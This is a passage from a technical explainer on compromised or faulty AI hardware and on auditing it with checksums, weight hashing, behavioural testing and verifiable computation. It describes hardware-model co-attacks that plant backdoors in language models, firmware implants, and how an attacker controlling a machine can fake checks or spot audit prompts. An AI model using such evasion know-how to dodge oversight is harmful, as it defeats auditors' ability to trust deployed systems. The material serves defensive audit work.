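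NVIDIA replied that memory protections block this path. If the operator has turned them on and they work as designed, that reply is convincing for an attacker who has taken over the host's software, but less so for one who controls the hardware or firmware that enforces the protections. Eclypsium sells products that monitor devices for this kind of tampering, so it benefits if customers take the threat seriously. That doesn't invalidate the demonstration, but it is a reason to want someone else to repeat it.

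### Altered chips

In 2023, researchers showed that a hardware trojan in an accelerator could by itself plant a backdoor in a traffic-sign recognition system. HAMLOCK (2025) split a backdoor in image classifiers between the model and the chip, so that it worked only when the two ran together. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to language models. When harmless requests contained the trigger, one of the paper's models refused 3.3% of them on clean hardware and 99.9% on the altered accelerator.

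The experiment was much smaller and simpler than a compromised data centre. The main tests used models with 1.5 to 6.7 billion parameters. The team got broadly similar results with two larger models, including a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, but did not test a current leading model. They added the trojan to a design for an FPGA, a chip with configurable logic. They based that design on an open-source one that runs a model with only 260,000 parameters, and an accelerator for a large model is far more complicated.

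The scenario also gives the attacker unusual access. Amgain and colleagues assume that a customer hands a trained model to a supplier, which prepares both the model and a custom accelerator to run it, and so can alter the two together. This is realistic for some small devices, but a manufacturer of general-purpose GPUs usually doesn't know which weights a customer will load years later. The attack also changes the weights. An owner who kept the original could look for those changes, although an honest supplier may also change the file when adapting the model to the chip.

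The team did not physically test a finished chip, for example by measuring its power use for signs of extra circuitry. Their estimate that the trojan raised power consumption by 0.07% came from design software. The study therefore does not show how well physical inspection would detect this kind of trojan.

Weight2Shell is the reverse case, a malicious model whose behaviour depends on an honest chip that computes exactly what the weights specify.

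### Lasting and transient damage

Whether a later audit can find the damage depends largely on where the damage is. A fault during training changes the weights that the developer saves, so an auditor can copy the saved weights to a clean computer and study them there for as long as necessary. If someone altered a finished model and the auditor has a copy from before the change, comparing the two files' hashes will immediately show that they differ.

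Accidental damage from training is harder to identify because there is no undamaged copy to compare the model with. The auditor can find out how the model behaves, but may be unable to tell whether an odd behavior came from a faulty chip, the data or the ordinary randomness of training. A clean audit might therefore find a lasting fault, but it could also miss it.

Changes to a running model's memory usually last only until the software reloads the weights. If someone had restarted the machine after the GPUHammer experiment, ResNet50 would have loaded from its undamaged file and recovered its 80% accuracy. Restarting a suspect server, often the first thing an engineer tries, can therefore repair the model and destroy the evidence. To catch the change, an auditor would need a copy of the memory from before the restart, obtained by a means the attacker did not control.

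Errors that occur only while a chip calculates are even harder to detect, because the weights in memory stay correct. The only trace may be the wrong answer. An auditor with a reliable record of the request and the answer could repeat the calculation on another machine, but testing a clean machine with other requests will show nothing unusual. Repeating the calculation on the suspect machine may not reproduce the error either, since many hardware defects appear only at certain temperatures or under certain loads.

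Backdoors that need both an altered model and an altered chip combine lasting and transient damage. The changes to the weights are lasting, so an auditor could in principle find them using a clean computer. The harmful behaviour is transient because it requires the altered chip, so an auditor who only watches how the model behaves on clean hardware would miss it.

Temporary damage can also become lasting. If software saves a model from memory after a bit has flipped, the error enters the file, and a developer who signs that file certifies the damaged version. Developers also train models on text written by other models. If a compromised accelerator produced some of that text, it could affect the new model's weights, even if they train and audit the new model entirely on sound hardware.

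## How likely is it that AI hardware has been compromised?

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far on equipment they owned or rented. Their work shows what is possible. For example, Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes changing a model's weights after the system has checked them. But this research provides little evidence of how often anyone attacks working AI systems in these ways. The evidence on that consists of a few confirmed cases, some disputed ones and a lot of reasoning about what attackers want.

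### Malicious circuits

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious circuit in a commercial AI accelerator. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026), an introduction to AI hardware threats in the trade publication TechTarget, gives attacks on GPU memory, ways around firmware protections, and counterfeit chips as examples.

How reassuring this is depends on how an attacker would work. Someone who altered an accelerator's design would put the same circuit into every chip of that model, so a single successful inspection anywhere in the world could expose it. The lack of any such discovery is modest evidence that nobody has done this. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker who altered a few chips for one customer. Suppose 100 chips in a million carry an extra circuit, and inspectors take apart 1,000 chips at random. Even if they never overlook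 the circuit, their chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%

Few organisations inspect chips this closely, and an intelligence agency that found something might well keep it secret.

### The H20 dispute

The most prominent allegation about an AI accelerator came from the Chinese government. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with US export limits. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to include location tracking, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Neither point shows that NVIDIA built such technology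 into the H20.

NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by the company's chief security officer, Reber, adds that NVIDIA should never build them, because hackers could exploit them too. Reber gives the example of the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip with a backdoor for the US government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

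Reber gives a plausible reason why NVIDIA wouldn't want a backdoor, but a seller's denial can't prove that there isn't one. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, similarly said in a report summarised by Chinascope that the denial lacked technical evidence. Companies have also cooperated with intelligence agencies before. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, the security company RSA accepted a $10 million contract to include an NSA component in some of its products.

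The accuser still has to prove the accusation, and CPO Magazine found no public evidence for it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, was sceptical because the announcement gave so little detail, according to a news report quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. Other commenters asked how a remote command would reach a GPU in a data centre that blocks outside connections.

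Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Beijing urged Chinese companies in August 2025 to avoid the H20, especially for government work. China also began to require a security review of NVIDIA's processors, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, but there appear to be no published findings. Newsday reported that in January 2026 the US government agreed to let NVIDIA sell China the more powerful H200 if a third party reviewed the chips before export. This review was a condition of US trade policy and did not settle the Chinese allegation.

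The allegation is therefore unproven, and it concerns tracking and shutdown more than integrity. A chip that reports its location or stops on command may still compute correctly while it runs. An auditor would worry more if the same channel let someone change the chip's firmware.

### The Supermicro reports

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to motherboards from Supermicro, a Californian server maker, and that Apple and Amazon had found them. All three companies denied the report and called for a retraction. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, notes that security experts disputed the technical details and that one of the named sources disavowed the story.

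Supermicro then hired an outside firm, Nardello & Co, to investigate (Menn, 2018, *Super Micro audit found no malicious chips in motherboards*). The investigators tested a sample of boards, including the type pictured in the article and some bought by companies it mentioned. They found no malicious hardware, as Supermicro (2018) told its customers. The US Department of Homeland Security and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already said they saw no reason to doubt the companies' denials. But ITPro's *Supermicro finds no evidence of China spy chip infiltration* points out that no official investigation preceded those statements.

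Bloomberg's reporters followed up with a broader account, *The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021), based on interviews with more than 50 people. They reported that the Pentagon had found unauthorised code in the startup firmware of thousands of Supermicro servers in 2010, and that Intel had traced a breach in 2014 to an update from Supermicro's website. They also repeated the claim about added chips, this time with named sources.

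Most of those named sources had second-hand information. Mukul Kumar, a former security chief at the chip designer Altera, described a warning from the FBI, but Altera didn't use Supermicro's products. Mike Janke, an investor, said that two companies he advised had examined altered boards but could not discuss the work publicly. Darren Mott, a retired FBI official, relayed what a colleague had told him. Robertson and Riley acknowledge that no customer has admitted to finding a malicious chip.

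Supermicro (2021) called the new report a "mishmash" and said that neither the government nor any customer had ever told it about such a chip. The NSA said it could not confirm that the Pentagon incident had happened. Hackett quotes Matt Tait, a security researcher, who thought the sourcing was far too indirect for such a large claim, given such blunt denials. Hackett also asked why no spy chip had turned up in public.

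The evidence for these incidents varies in strength. It is strongest for the compromised update, since Intel confirmed that in 2014 it dealt with a problem in another company's software on two Intel systems, though it reported no harm. Supermicro says it could not verify the issue an Intel employee had asked about, but that it took precautions and later retired the update site. The claim about the Pentagon's servers depends on unnamed former officials. The claim that chips were added has not been proven, but the 2018 audit did not rule it out. Officials told Robertson and Riley that the chips appeared only in small batches, which a sample could easily miss.

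A former manager of a Marine network centre in Iraq testified in a 2010 US criminal case that the military had found Lenovo laptops with a chip that recorded data and sent it to China. Lenovo said it had been unaware of the testimony and had received no reports of problems. Neither this allegation nor the one about Supermicro involved an AI accelerator, but Supermicro now sells many of the servers that hold NVIDIA's chips.

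### Firmware attacks

Firmware is a much better documented problem. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how NVIDIA security researchers studied firmware for management controllers, the small computers that administer servers. Many server makers use this firmware, which American Megatrends supplied. Without the source code, the team found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits.

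One exploit let the team take over the controller without logging in. From there, they reached the server's main operating system without its password. They also confirmed that they could switch off Secure Boot, which is supposed to stop a server from starting unapproved software. The firmware lacked several protections long standard on ordinary computers. NVIDIA's own DGX H100, an AI server, also relies on a management controller.

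The team presented this work in 2023, and American Megatrends has since developed fixes. The study covered only one firmware package, so it can't show how common such flaws are elsewhere, but later discoveries suggest the problem was not unusual. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* reports that the security firm Binarly found one of Supermicro's fixes was incomplete, so attackers could still install malicious startup firmware remotely. In January 2026, Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* announced two more flaws in its management controllers and said the company knew of no malicious use.

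Criminals or spies have used this route. The Iranian security firm Amnpardaz found iLOBleed, a malicious program hidden in the management controllers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* says Amnpardaz first saw it in 2020, and only in Iran. The program affected two older generations of servers. Newer ones have stronger hardware protection, but Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* says an attacker may be able to bypass it by installing older firmware.

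In a second confirmed case, attackers exploited a flaw that let them remotely create an administrator account on a management controller without logging in. *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* reports that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws. CISA gave no details, so it isn't clear whether the victims ran AI systems. Still, these cases show that people attack real servers in this way, while nobody has publicly shown that anyone has attacked them through malicious circuits in accelerators.

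### Smuggled and counterfeit chips

AI hardware sometimes ends up where it should not. US prosecutors say that one scheme sent 400 of NVIDIA's A100 GPUs to China between October 2024 and January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). In March 2026, they charged a Supermicro co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to divert servers to China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that no company could stop it alone.

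These smuggling cases show that manufacturers can lose track of expensive machines, and so can't vouch for everyone who has handled them. Smuggling a chip doesn't alter what it computes, though, and none of the cases involved a claim of sabotage.

US officials have hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers, according to a Reuters report carried in The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). In a 2024 case, some trackers were inside the servers themselves. Nothing suggests that these trackers interfered with the computing, but someone evidently opened the servers and added hardware before delivery. Resellers later found and removed trackers from other machines, so this method risks discovery.

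Osborne reports that fake chips are entering distribution channels. A typical counterfeiter wants to sell a cheap or used part at a high price and gains nothing from controlling a model's answers, so a buyer is more likely to get an unreliable chip than a sabotaged one. But if a counterfeit passes the buyer's checks, a sabotaged part might too.

### Would an attacker bother with hardware?

The best reason to doubt that hardware sabotage is common is that attackers usually have easier options, such as stealing a password, exploiting a flaw in the serving software, bribing an employee or poisoning the training data. If one of these works, they have little reason to spend years infiltrating a chip designer. Software attacks are also easier to adjust. An attacker who alters a circuit has to anticipate how customers will use it years later, and can't fix a mistake after manufacture.

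A government might weigh this differently, because it may want access to a few military or commercial systems for many years, and software access can disappear with the next update. Robertson and Riley's account, if true, is an example of such a long-term effort, since it describes repeated attempts over several years through one supplier. Hardware may also offer better deniability, because a malicious circuit can look like a design error and many companies handle a chip before its owner does.

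A simple calculation shows how both arguments can be right. If access is worth *v* a year, lasts an average of *t* years and costs *c* to obtain, the attacker's expected gain is

*v* × *t* − *c*

Suppose, for illustration, that a software attack costs $1 million and gives half a year of access on average, after allowing for failed attempts, while a hardware attack costs $50 million and gives three years. If a year of access is worth *v* million dollars to the attacker, the hardware attack is the better choice when 3*v* − 50 is greater than 0.5*v* − 1, that is, when access is worth more than about $20 million a year. Few criminals would value access to one company's model that highly, but a government might.

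The calculation leaves out the consequences of being caught. If a country sabotaged chips from its own factories and someone proved it, customers might abandon its whole industry. That risk strongly deters a country that exports many chips, but is less of a deterrent to one that tampers with someone else's products. The calculation also treats software and hardware as separate choices, whereas a firmware implant often combines them. The attacker gets in through an ordinary software flaw, then hides the implant where reinstalling the operating system won't remove it. This gives a government much of the persistence it wants without the expense of altering a chip.

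### Which compromises deserve most weight?

The table compares the main ways to compromise hardware deliberately. Its entries are rough judgements, because nobody has published reliable figures for the cost or frequency of these attacks.

| | Change during design or fabrication | Firmware implant | Tampering on site or in transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very high | Low if a known flaw is unpatched, otherwise moderate | Moderate for each machine |
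| Access needed | Insiders or stolen credentials at a designer, supplier or factory | A network route to the device, or control of its updates | Physical access to the machine |
| Reach | Potentially every chip of one model | One server or a whole fleet | Usually a few machines |
| Risk of discovery | Low for each buyer, but one find could expose the whole operation | Moderate, and higher if the owner checks firmware independently | Moderate to high, since people may see the intruder or find the added part |

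Firmware implants deserve the most concern. Attackers have already used them on real servers, researchers keep finding flaws that would allow more, and the same attack can work on thousands of machines. Attacks that flip bits in a GPU's memory take fairly little effort, since the attacker only needs to run a program on a vulnerable card, but the evidence for them comes from experiments. Tampering on site or in transit comes next, mainly as a threat to a few valuable systems whose location the attacker knows. A malicious change during fabrication is probably the least likely, though it could affect the most machines.

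Firmware attacks are fairly secure as the top-ranked risk because some have been confirmed. The ranking of on-site tampering above fabrication attacks is much less certain. It depends mostly on what the attacks would cost, and a successful fabrication attack might leave no public record. For a defence ministry that buys chips made in a rival country, fabrication attacks could reasonably rank above on-site tampering. One independently verified malicious circuit in an accelerator would also be enough to change the ranking.

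Accidental faults are more certain than any of these threats. A company that trains a model on tens of thousands of accelerators should expect some of them to produce wrong results.

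## What can checks on the suspect machine still catch?

The argument that software cannot verify the machine it runs on applies fully only when an attacker controls the whole machine. Checks on the suspect machine can work well against accidental faults and weaker attackers, and some add little enough overhead to run all the time.

### Screening for faulty chips

Large operators look for faulty chips by running calculations whose answers they already know. Meta's *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes running such tests during maintenance or at fixed intervals. Meta (2025) reports that it now tests its whole fleet this way every 45 to 60 days. It also runs much shorter tests alongside ordinary work, which reach every machine within days. A third tool looks for suspicious patterns in software errors instead of running tests, and Meta says it outperforms the testing methods by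 41%.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* describes a test closer to real AI work. A cloud company trains a small language model on each newly installed machine and compares the results with values computed in advance. This works because the company fixes the order of every operation, so all sound machines produce identical numbers.

Screening finds many faulty chips, but slowly. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Google's data centres that about 5,000 chips per million have defects that manufacturers' tests miss, and that about 1,000 per million silently corrupt data. On one type of server, a few days of testing before use found 12% of the defective machines, and later tests found another 29%. Engineers found 49% by following up warning signs in the machines' records, and checks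 built into important services found the last 10%. These are shares of the machines that Google eventually caught, so they overstate the share of all defective machines that each method finds.

Short tests often miss faulty hardware, partly because errors are rare. In training jobs at Google, known faulty accelerators produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or roughly one every 1,100 hours. If errors came at a steady rate, a 24-hour test would have about a 2% chance of catching one.

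Real errors are intermittent. Of the 15 faulty machines in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, three made no errors in one experiment, and another trained a model correctly for about 450 steps before the weights began to drift. Measuring the machines closely also slowed them, which seemed to make errors rarer. Chip makers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of the suspect chips that Google returned to them, though some of those chips were probably sound. An auditor should therefore test a machine under its normal load, and should treat a clean second test as only weak evidence that the machine is sound.

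### Checksums inside matrix multiplication

Software can check the job itself instead of testing the chip between jobs. In 1984, Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced a way to do this for matrix multiplication, known as algorithm-based fault tolerance. It calculates from the inputs what the rows or columns of the result should add up to.

Take two small matrices, with each inner bracket as a row:

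*A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

Their product is

*C* = *A* × *B* = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The columns of *A* add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these two sums by *B* predicts the column sums of *C*:

4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62

4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

The columns of *C* do add up to 62 and 72. If the chip had returned 44 instead of 43, the first column would have added up to 63, and the software would have detected an error.

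Row sums can show where the error is. The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15, so the second row of *C* should add up to 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. With the faulty entry, it adds up to 94. The faulty entry is where the failing row and column cross, and it is 1 too large, so the software can correct it without repeating the multiplication.

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications, but predicting the column sums of the product takes only *n*². When *n* is 4,096, the check needs less than a thousandth as many multiplications. The real overhead is higher, partly because the check has to read extra data from memory. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) points out that memory access is already the main limit on the speed of a running language model.

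*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues, 2026) measured an overhead of about 6% to 13% on language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) reported an average overhead of 11.98% on Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator, compared with more than 200% for duplicating the calculation.

Altenbernd and colleagues also tried a less demanding check, which tests only whether each entry is too large to be possible. A correct entry of *C* can't exceed the length of its row in *A* times the length of its column in *B*. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the entry 43, the limit is 5 × √74, or about 43.01, so 44 would fail. To save memory, the team used one limit for the whole matrix, based on the longest row of *A* and the longest column of *B*. In this example that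 limit is 5 × 10 = 50, so 44 would pass.

Even so, the lighter check did 99% as well as checksums on the main layers of ordinary language models, with an overhead below 5%. It did only 55% as well on the "router" of a mixture-of-experts model, which decides which parts of the model process each token. Small errors matter more there because they can send a token to the wrong part.

Either check can pass even when the inputs are wrong, because it tests only the arithmetic. Suppose someone changes the 7 in *B* to 8 before the multiplication starts. The first column of *C* then adds up to 21 + 47 = 68, and the prediction, which uses the altered *B*, is also 68. To catch the change, the software needs sums it saved while the weights were still correct. The saved row sums, 11 and 15, give a predicted total of 93 for the second row of *C*, but that row now adds up to 97.

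### The rounding problem

The example uses whole numbers, but AI models mostly use number formats in which results are rounded. Rounding makes the predicted and actual sums differ slightly even on a fault-free chip, so the software must allow some difference. If it allows too little, it raises false alarms, and if it allows too much, it misses real faults.

The classical allowance is proportional to *n* × *u*, where *n* is the number of products in each sum and *u* measures how coarsely the format rounds. The mathematics behind it requires *n* × *u* to be at most 0.01. For a model with *n* = 4,096, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* gives about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers, which is within the limit, and about 32 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, which is far above it. The paper reports that using the classical allowance with bfloat16 anyway raised false alarms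 on healthy machines.

Gao and colleagues instead calculate the allowance from the average, largest and smallest values in each row. They had no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting. In their main tests, they caught every flip in the four highest bits of a number's exponent, but only 0% to 20% of flips in its lowest bit. They could make the check about 1,000 times finer by running it before the chip rounds its result to 16 bits, but this requires rewriting the multiplication program.

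In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) measured the normal differences over 20,000 multiplications on one GPU and set the allowance to give about one false alarm per million multiplications. The check caught 304 of 400 single-bit flips in the exponent, or 76%, short of the 90% target Khosla had set in advance. It caught none of the 600 samples with flips in the least significant bits. Khosla also found a bug in the analysis. A simple "greater than" comparison had counted faults as passes when they made the difference infinite or undefined.

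In all of these experiments, the researchers inserted the errors themselves. Results from chips with real faults are much worse. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* tried checksums on 15 faulty machines, using 32-bit numbers so that the classical allowance would be valid. The checksums flagged errors frequently on only one machine. They may have missed errors that were too small or that occurred outside the matrix multiplications, or the extra work may have changed the load enough to prevent some errors. This is one study with one kind of checksum, but it is the best evidence available on real faults. It suggests that an auditor should treat a passed checksum as only weak evidence that a chip is sound.

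Another problem is that checksums don't always cover every step of the computation. Fast software for attention, the step in which a model relates each word to earlier ones, combines several operations into a single program, which makes the intermediate results hard to check with a standard checksum. Altenbernd and colleagues left attention unprotected. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) derives a checksum that hardware could compute while computing attention. In *FT-Transformer* (2025), a redesigned checksum covered 92.5% of inserted errors at one error rate, compared with 48% for a traditional one.

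Some designers deliberately let small errors through. *ReaLM* (2025) studies which errors a language model can tolerate and avoids redoing the calculation for those. This is sensible for an engineer who wants good answers with less computation, but less suitable for an auditor concerned with integrity, because an error that leaves average scores unchanged can still change a particular answer.

### Hashing the weights in GPU memory

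Hashing compares the weights with a reference, so it can reveal changes that a checksum computed from the altered weights would miss. Operators have usually hashed the weights on the server's main processor, before they reach the GPU. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), this takes several minutes for a 100-gigabyte model, which is too slow to repeat often.

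A GPU can hash a model's weights much faster than the main processor can. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many blocks at once. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until one value remains, which forms a structure called a Merkle tree. For GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, this was up to 269 times faster than the main processor, which needed up to 26 seconds. With SHA-256, a common hash function that modern processors have special instructions for, the same GPU was at most 30 times faster.

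Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, propose repeating the hash while the model is in use. They say a GPU could check 100 gigabytes in seconds, which is plausible because the fastest GPUs they cite can read about 3,000 gigabytes per second from memory. Gan and Ghodsi's measurements are firmer evidence, though their models were much smaller. A hash that occupied the whole GPU for one second out of every 30 would use about 3% of its time.

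The next hash would find a flipped bit that is still in memory, but a temporary change might come and go between two hashes. If a change lasts *d* seconds, starts at a random moment, and the software takes a near-instant hash every *T* seconds, the chance of catching it is

*d* / *T*, when *d* is less than *T*

Hashing every 30 seconds has a 10% chance of catching a change that lasts 3 seconds. Hashing at unpredictable times stops an attacker from planning around the schedule, as long as the attacker can't read or control it.

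The software can also hash each part of the model separately. *Crossfire* (2025) did this on small networks that process graphs, such as the structure of a molecule, and kept only a four-byte hash of each weight matrix. A random change has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of leaving the hash the same, so four bytes are ample for detecting accidental changes.

A hash of the weights does not cover activations, which differ for every request and so have no reference value. Errors in activations can persist because a language model caches some of them and reuses them for every later token. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned the cache off, fewer of their inserted faults changed the model's output unnoticed, because the model recomputed those values each time. Operators would have to hash the library code in GPU memory as well as the weights, because the GPUBreach team altered that code.

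Neither GPU hashing system is meant to detect a compromised GPU. Gan and Ghodsi consider only tampering before the weights reach GPU memory, and they assume the user's machine is secure. Spoczynski and Melara also consider later tampering, but their system requires the user to trust the GPU's computing circuits.

### Testing the model and chip together

Sending prompts to the deployed system can reveal problems that no test on a clean machine would. A few requests containing the trigger would have exposed the backdoor that Amgain and colleagues split between a model and an accelerator, but an auditor would have included the trigger only by luck.

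How much luck depends on how many requests the fault affects. If it spoils a fraction *p* of them and the auditor sends *n* independent test requests, the chance of seeing at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fault affects one request in 100, 300 tests have a 95% chance of finding it. If it affects one in a million, 10,000 tests have only a 1% chance, and the auditor would need about 3 million to reach 95%. A deliberate trigger can be far rarer than that. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^20 five-word sequences, so random prompts would practically never contain one particular five-word phrase.

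The tests also have to reach the faulty accelerator. If one accelerator in 1,000 is faulty and spoils 1% of the requests it handles, only one in 100,000 of the service's requests goes wrong. An auditor who sends 300 prompts to the service will almost certainly miss the fault, while one who sends 300 prompts to each accelerator will probably find it. Auditors therefore need to know which accelerator handled each prompt, and many services don't show this to outsiders.

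The formula applies only if the auditor can recognise a bad answer. That is easy when a damaged model produces nonsense, but harder when it gets slightly worse. Suppose a fault lowers a model's score on a set of questions from 80% to 78%. With 1,600 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about one percentage point, so the drop would be barely distinguishable from bad luck. It helps to use questions with exact answers and to turn off random token selection, so that the auditor can compare individual answers instead of averages.

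### When the attacker controls the check

If an attacker controls only part of the machine, whether a check works depends partly on where it runs. When one accelerator is compromised, the server's main processor can compare the checksums or hash a copy of the accelerator's memory, but this works only if the processor receives the true contents. The check fails if the compromised part reads the memory or reports the result, even if most of the machine is sound.

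An attacker who controls the whole machine can fake any checksum or hash it reports. Behavioural testing still has some value because the auditor can judge the answers on another computer. To avoid detection, the attacker has to answer well whenever a request might be a test. If tests look exactly like ordinary requests, the attacker can't spoil the answers to 1% of ordinary requests without also spoiling about 1% of the test answers, which the auditor would soon notice.

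Software audits work best against widespread, obvious harm, which even an attacker with complete control of the machine can't do unnoticed. But few audits look like ordinary use, so an attacker may be able to recognize them. The prompts often arrive in batches from a known account, and many concern unusual subjects, such as weapons. Even disguised tests don't help much against rare, targeted harm.

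| Check | Random faults | Attacker controls part of the machine | Attacker controls the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums in matrix multiplication | Catch many large errors, but miss small ones and errors in other operations | Hold if a sound part compares the sums, and reveal altered weights only if it uses sums saved earlier | Fail, because the attacker controls the sums and the comparison |
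| Repeated hashing of weights | Finds lasting changes to stored weights, but not errors in arithmetic or activations | Holds if sound parts read and hash the memory, but can miss changes between checks | Fails, because the attacker can return the expected hash |
| Testing the deployed system | Finds frequent errors quickly and rare ones seldom | Finds broad effects if the tests reach the compromised part, but rarely finds a hidden trigger | Holds against widespread harm if tests look like ordinary requests, and fails if the attacker can recognise them |

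## Can a proof make an untrusted chip's output trustworthy?

To catch an attacker who controls a whole machine, an auditor must check the machine's work on a separate computer they trust. That computer would need to be as powerful as the suspect machine to repeat all the work, but for many calculations, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. Cryptographers call the party that runs the computation the prover and the party that checks it the verifier.

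### Freivalds' test

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in running a language model. The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check it in the 1970s. Suppose an untrusted chip returns *C* as the product of two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*. The verifier picks a vector *r* of *n* random numbers and checks whether

*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

The verifier multiplies *B* by *r* to get another vector, then multiplies *A* by that vector, so it never multiplies two matrices together. If *C* is correct, the two sides are always equal.

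If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *A* × *B* − *C* has at least one entry that isn't zero. Call it *D*ᵢₖ, in row *i* and column *k*. The wrong answer passes only if *D* × *r* is zero in every row, including row *i*:

*D*ᵢ₁*r*₁ + *D*ᵢ₂*r*₂ + … + *D*ᵢₙ*r*ₙ = 0

Once the verifier has picked every number in *r* except *r*ₖ, at most one value of *r*ₖ can make this sum zero. So if the verifier picks each number from *s* equally likely values, a wrong *C* passes with a probability of at most 1/*s*. If the only values are 0 and 1, this probability is at most one half, and 20 independent tests reduce it to at most about one in a million. Proof systems usually work with remainders after division by a large prime number, and pick from all the possible remainders. With a prime near 2^31, a wrong *C* passes a single test with a probability of at most about one in 2 billion.

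The matrices from the checksum example show how this works. There, *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and *C* = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. If *r* = (2, 5), then

*B* × *r* = (40, 54)

*A* × (40, 54) = (148, 336)

*C* × *r* = (148, 336)

If the chip had returned 44 instead of 43, the last line would have been (148, 338), and the test would have failed.

The verifier has to keep *r* hidden until the chip has returned *C*. A chip that had *r* in advance could add 5 to the first entry of the second row and subtract 2 from the second entry, which gives [48, 48]. Since 48 × 2 + 48 × 5 is also 336, this wrong answer would pass. The row-sum checksum has the same weakness because it is the same test with every number in *r* set to 1. It works against accidental errors, but an attacker can choose errors that cancel out.

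For *n* = 8,192, multiplying the matrices takes about

2 × 8,192³ ≈ 1.1 trillion operations

The test needs three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, or

3 × 2 × 8,192² ≈ 0.4 billion operations

Checking is therefore about 2,700 times cheaper than multiplying, and the ratio, *n*/3, grows with the size of the matrices.

### Slalom

*Slalom* (2018) ran neural networks using an untrusted GPU. A trusted program ran on the main processor inside SGX, Intel's isolation hardware. It sent the large multiplications to the GPU, checked the results with Freivalds' test, and calculated the simpler steps between multiplications itself.

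A model that processes one item at a time multiplies a vector *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. The basic test saves nothing here, because multiplying *W* by *r* takes as much work as the original calculation. But the weights stay the same from one request to the next, so the trusted program can calculate *s* = *W* × *r* once in advance. When the GPU returns *y* as the product of *x* and *W*, the program only has to check that

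*x* · *s* = *y* · *r*

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. For *n* = 8,192, calculating *y* takes about 134 million operations and checking it takes about 33,000. The program has to keep *r* secret for as long as it reuses it.

With this method, several image classifiers ran 6 to 20 times faster than they did entirely inside SGX. Slalom had to convert the models to integers first, to avoid the rounding problem that also affects checksums. The trusted program also has to take part in every layer of every request, which would slow down a large language model considerably. Because SGX is part of the main processor, Slalom protects against a compromised GPU but not against an attacker who controls the whole machine.

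### From one multiplication to a whole model

Most recent systems for checking a whole model from outside rely on the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. It lets a verifier check the sum of an enormous number of terms without adding them up.

Suppose a prover says that the expression

*g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*y* + 4*xy*

adds up to 14 over the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The protocol replaces the variables with random numbers, one at a time:

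1. The prover adds up the cases for *y*, leaves *x* as a variable and sends the result, 8*x* + 3.
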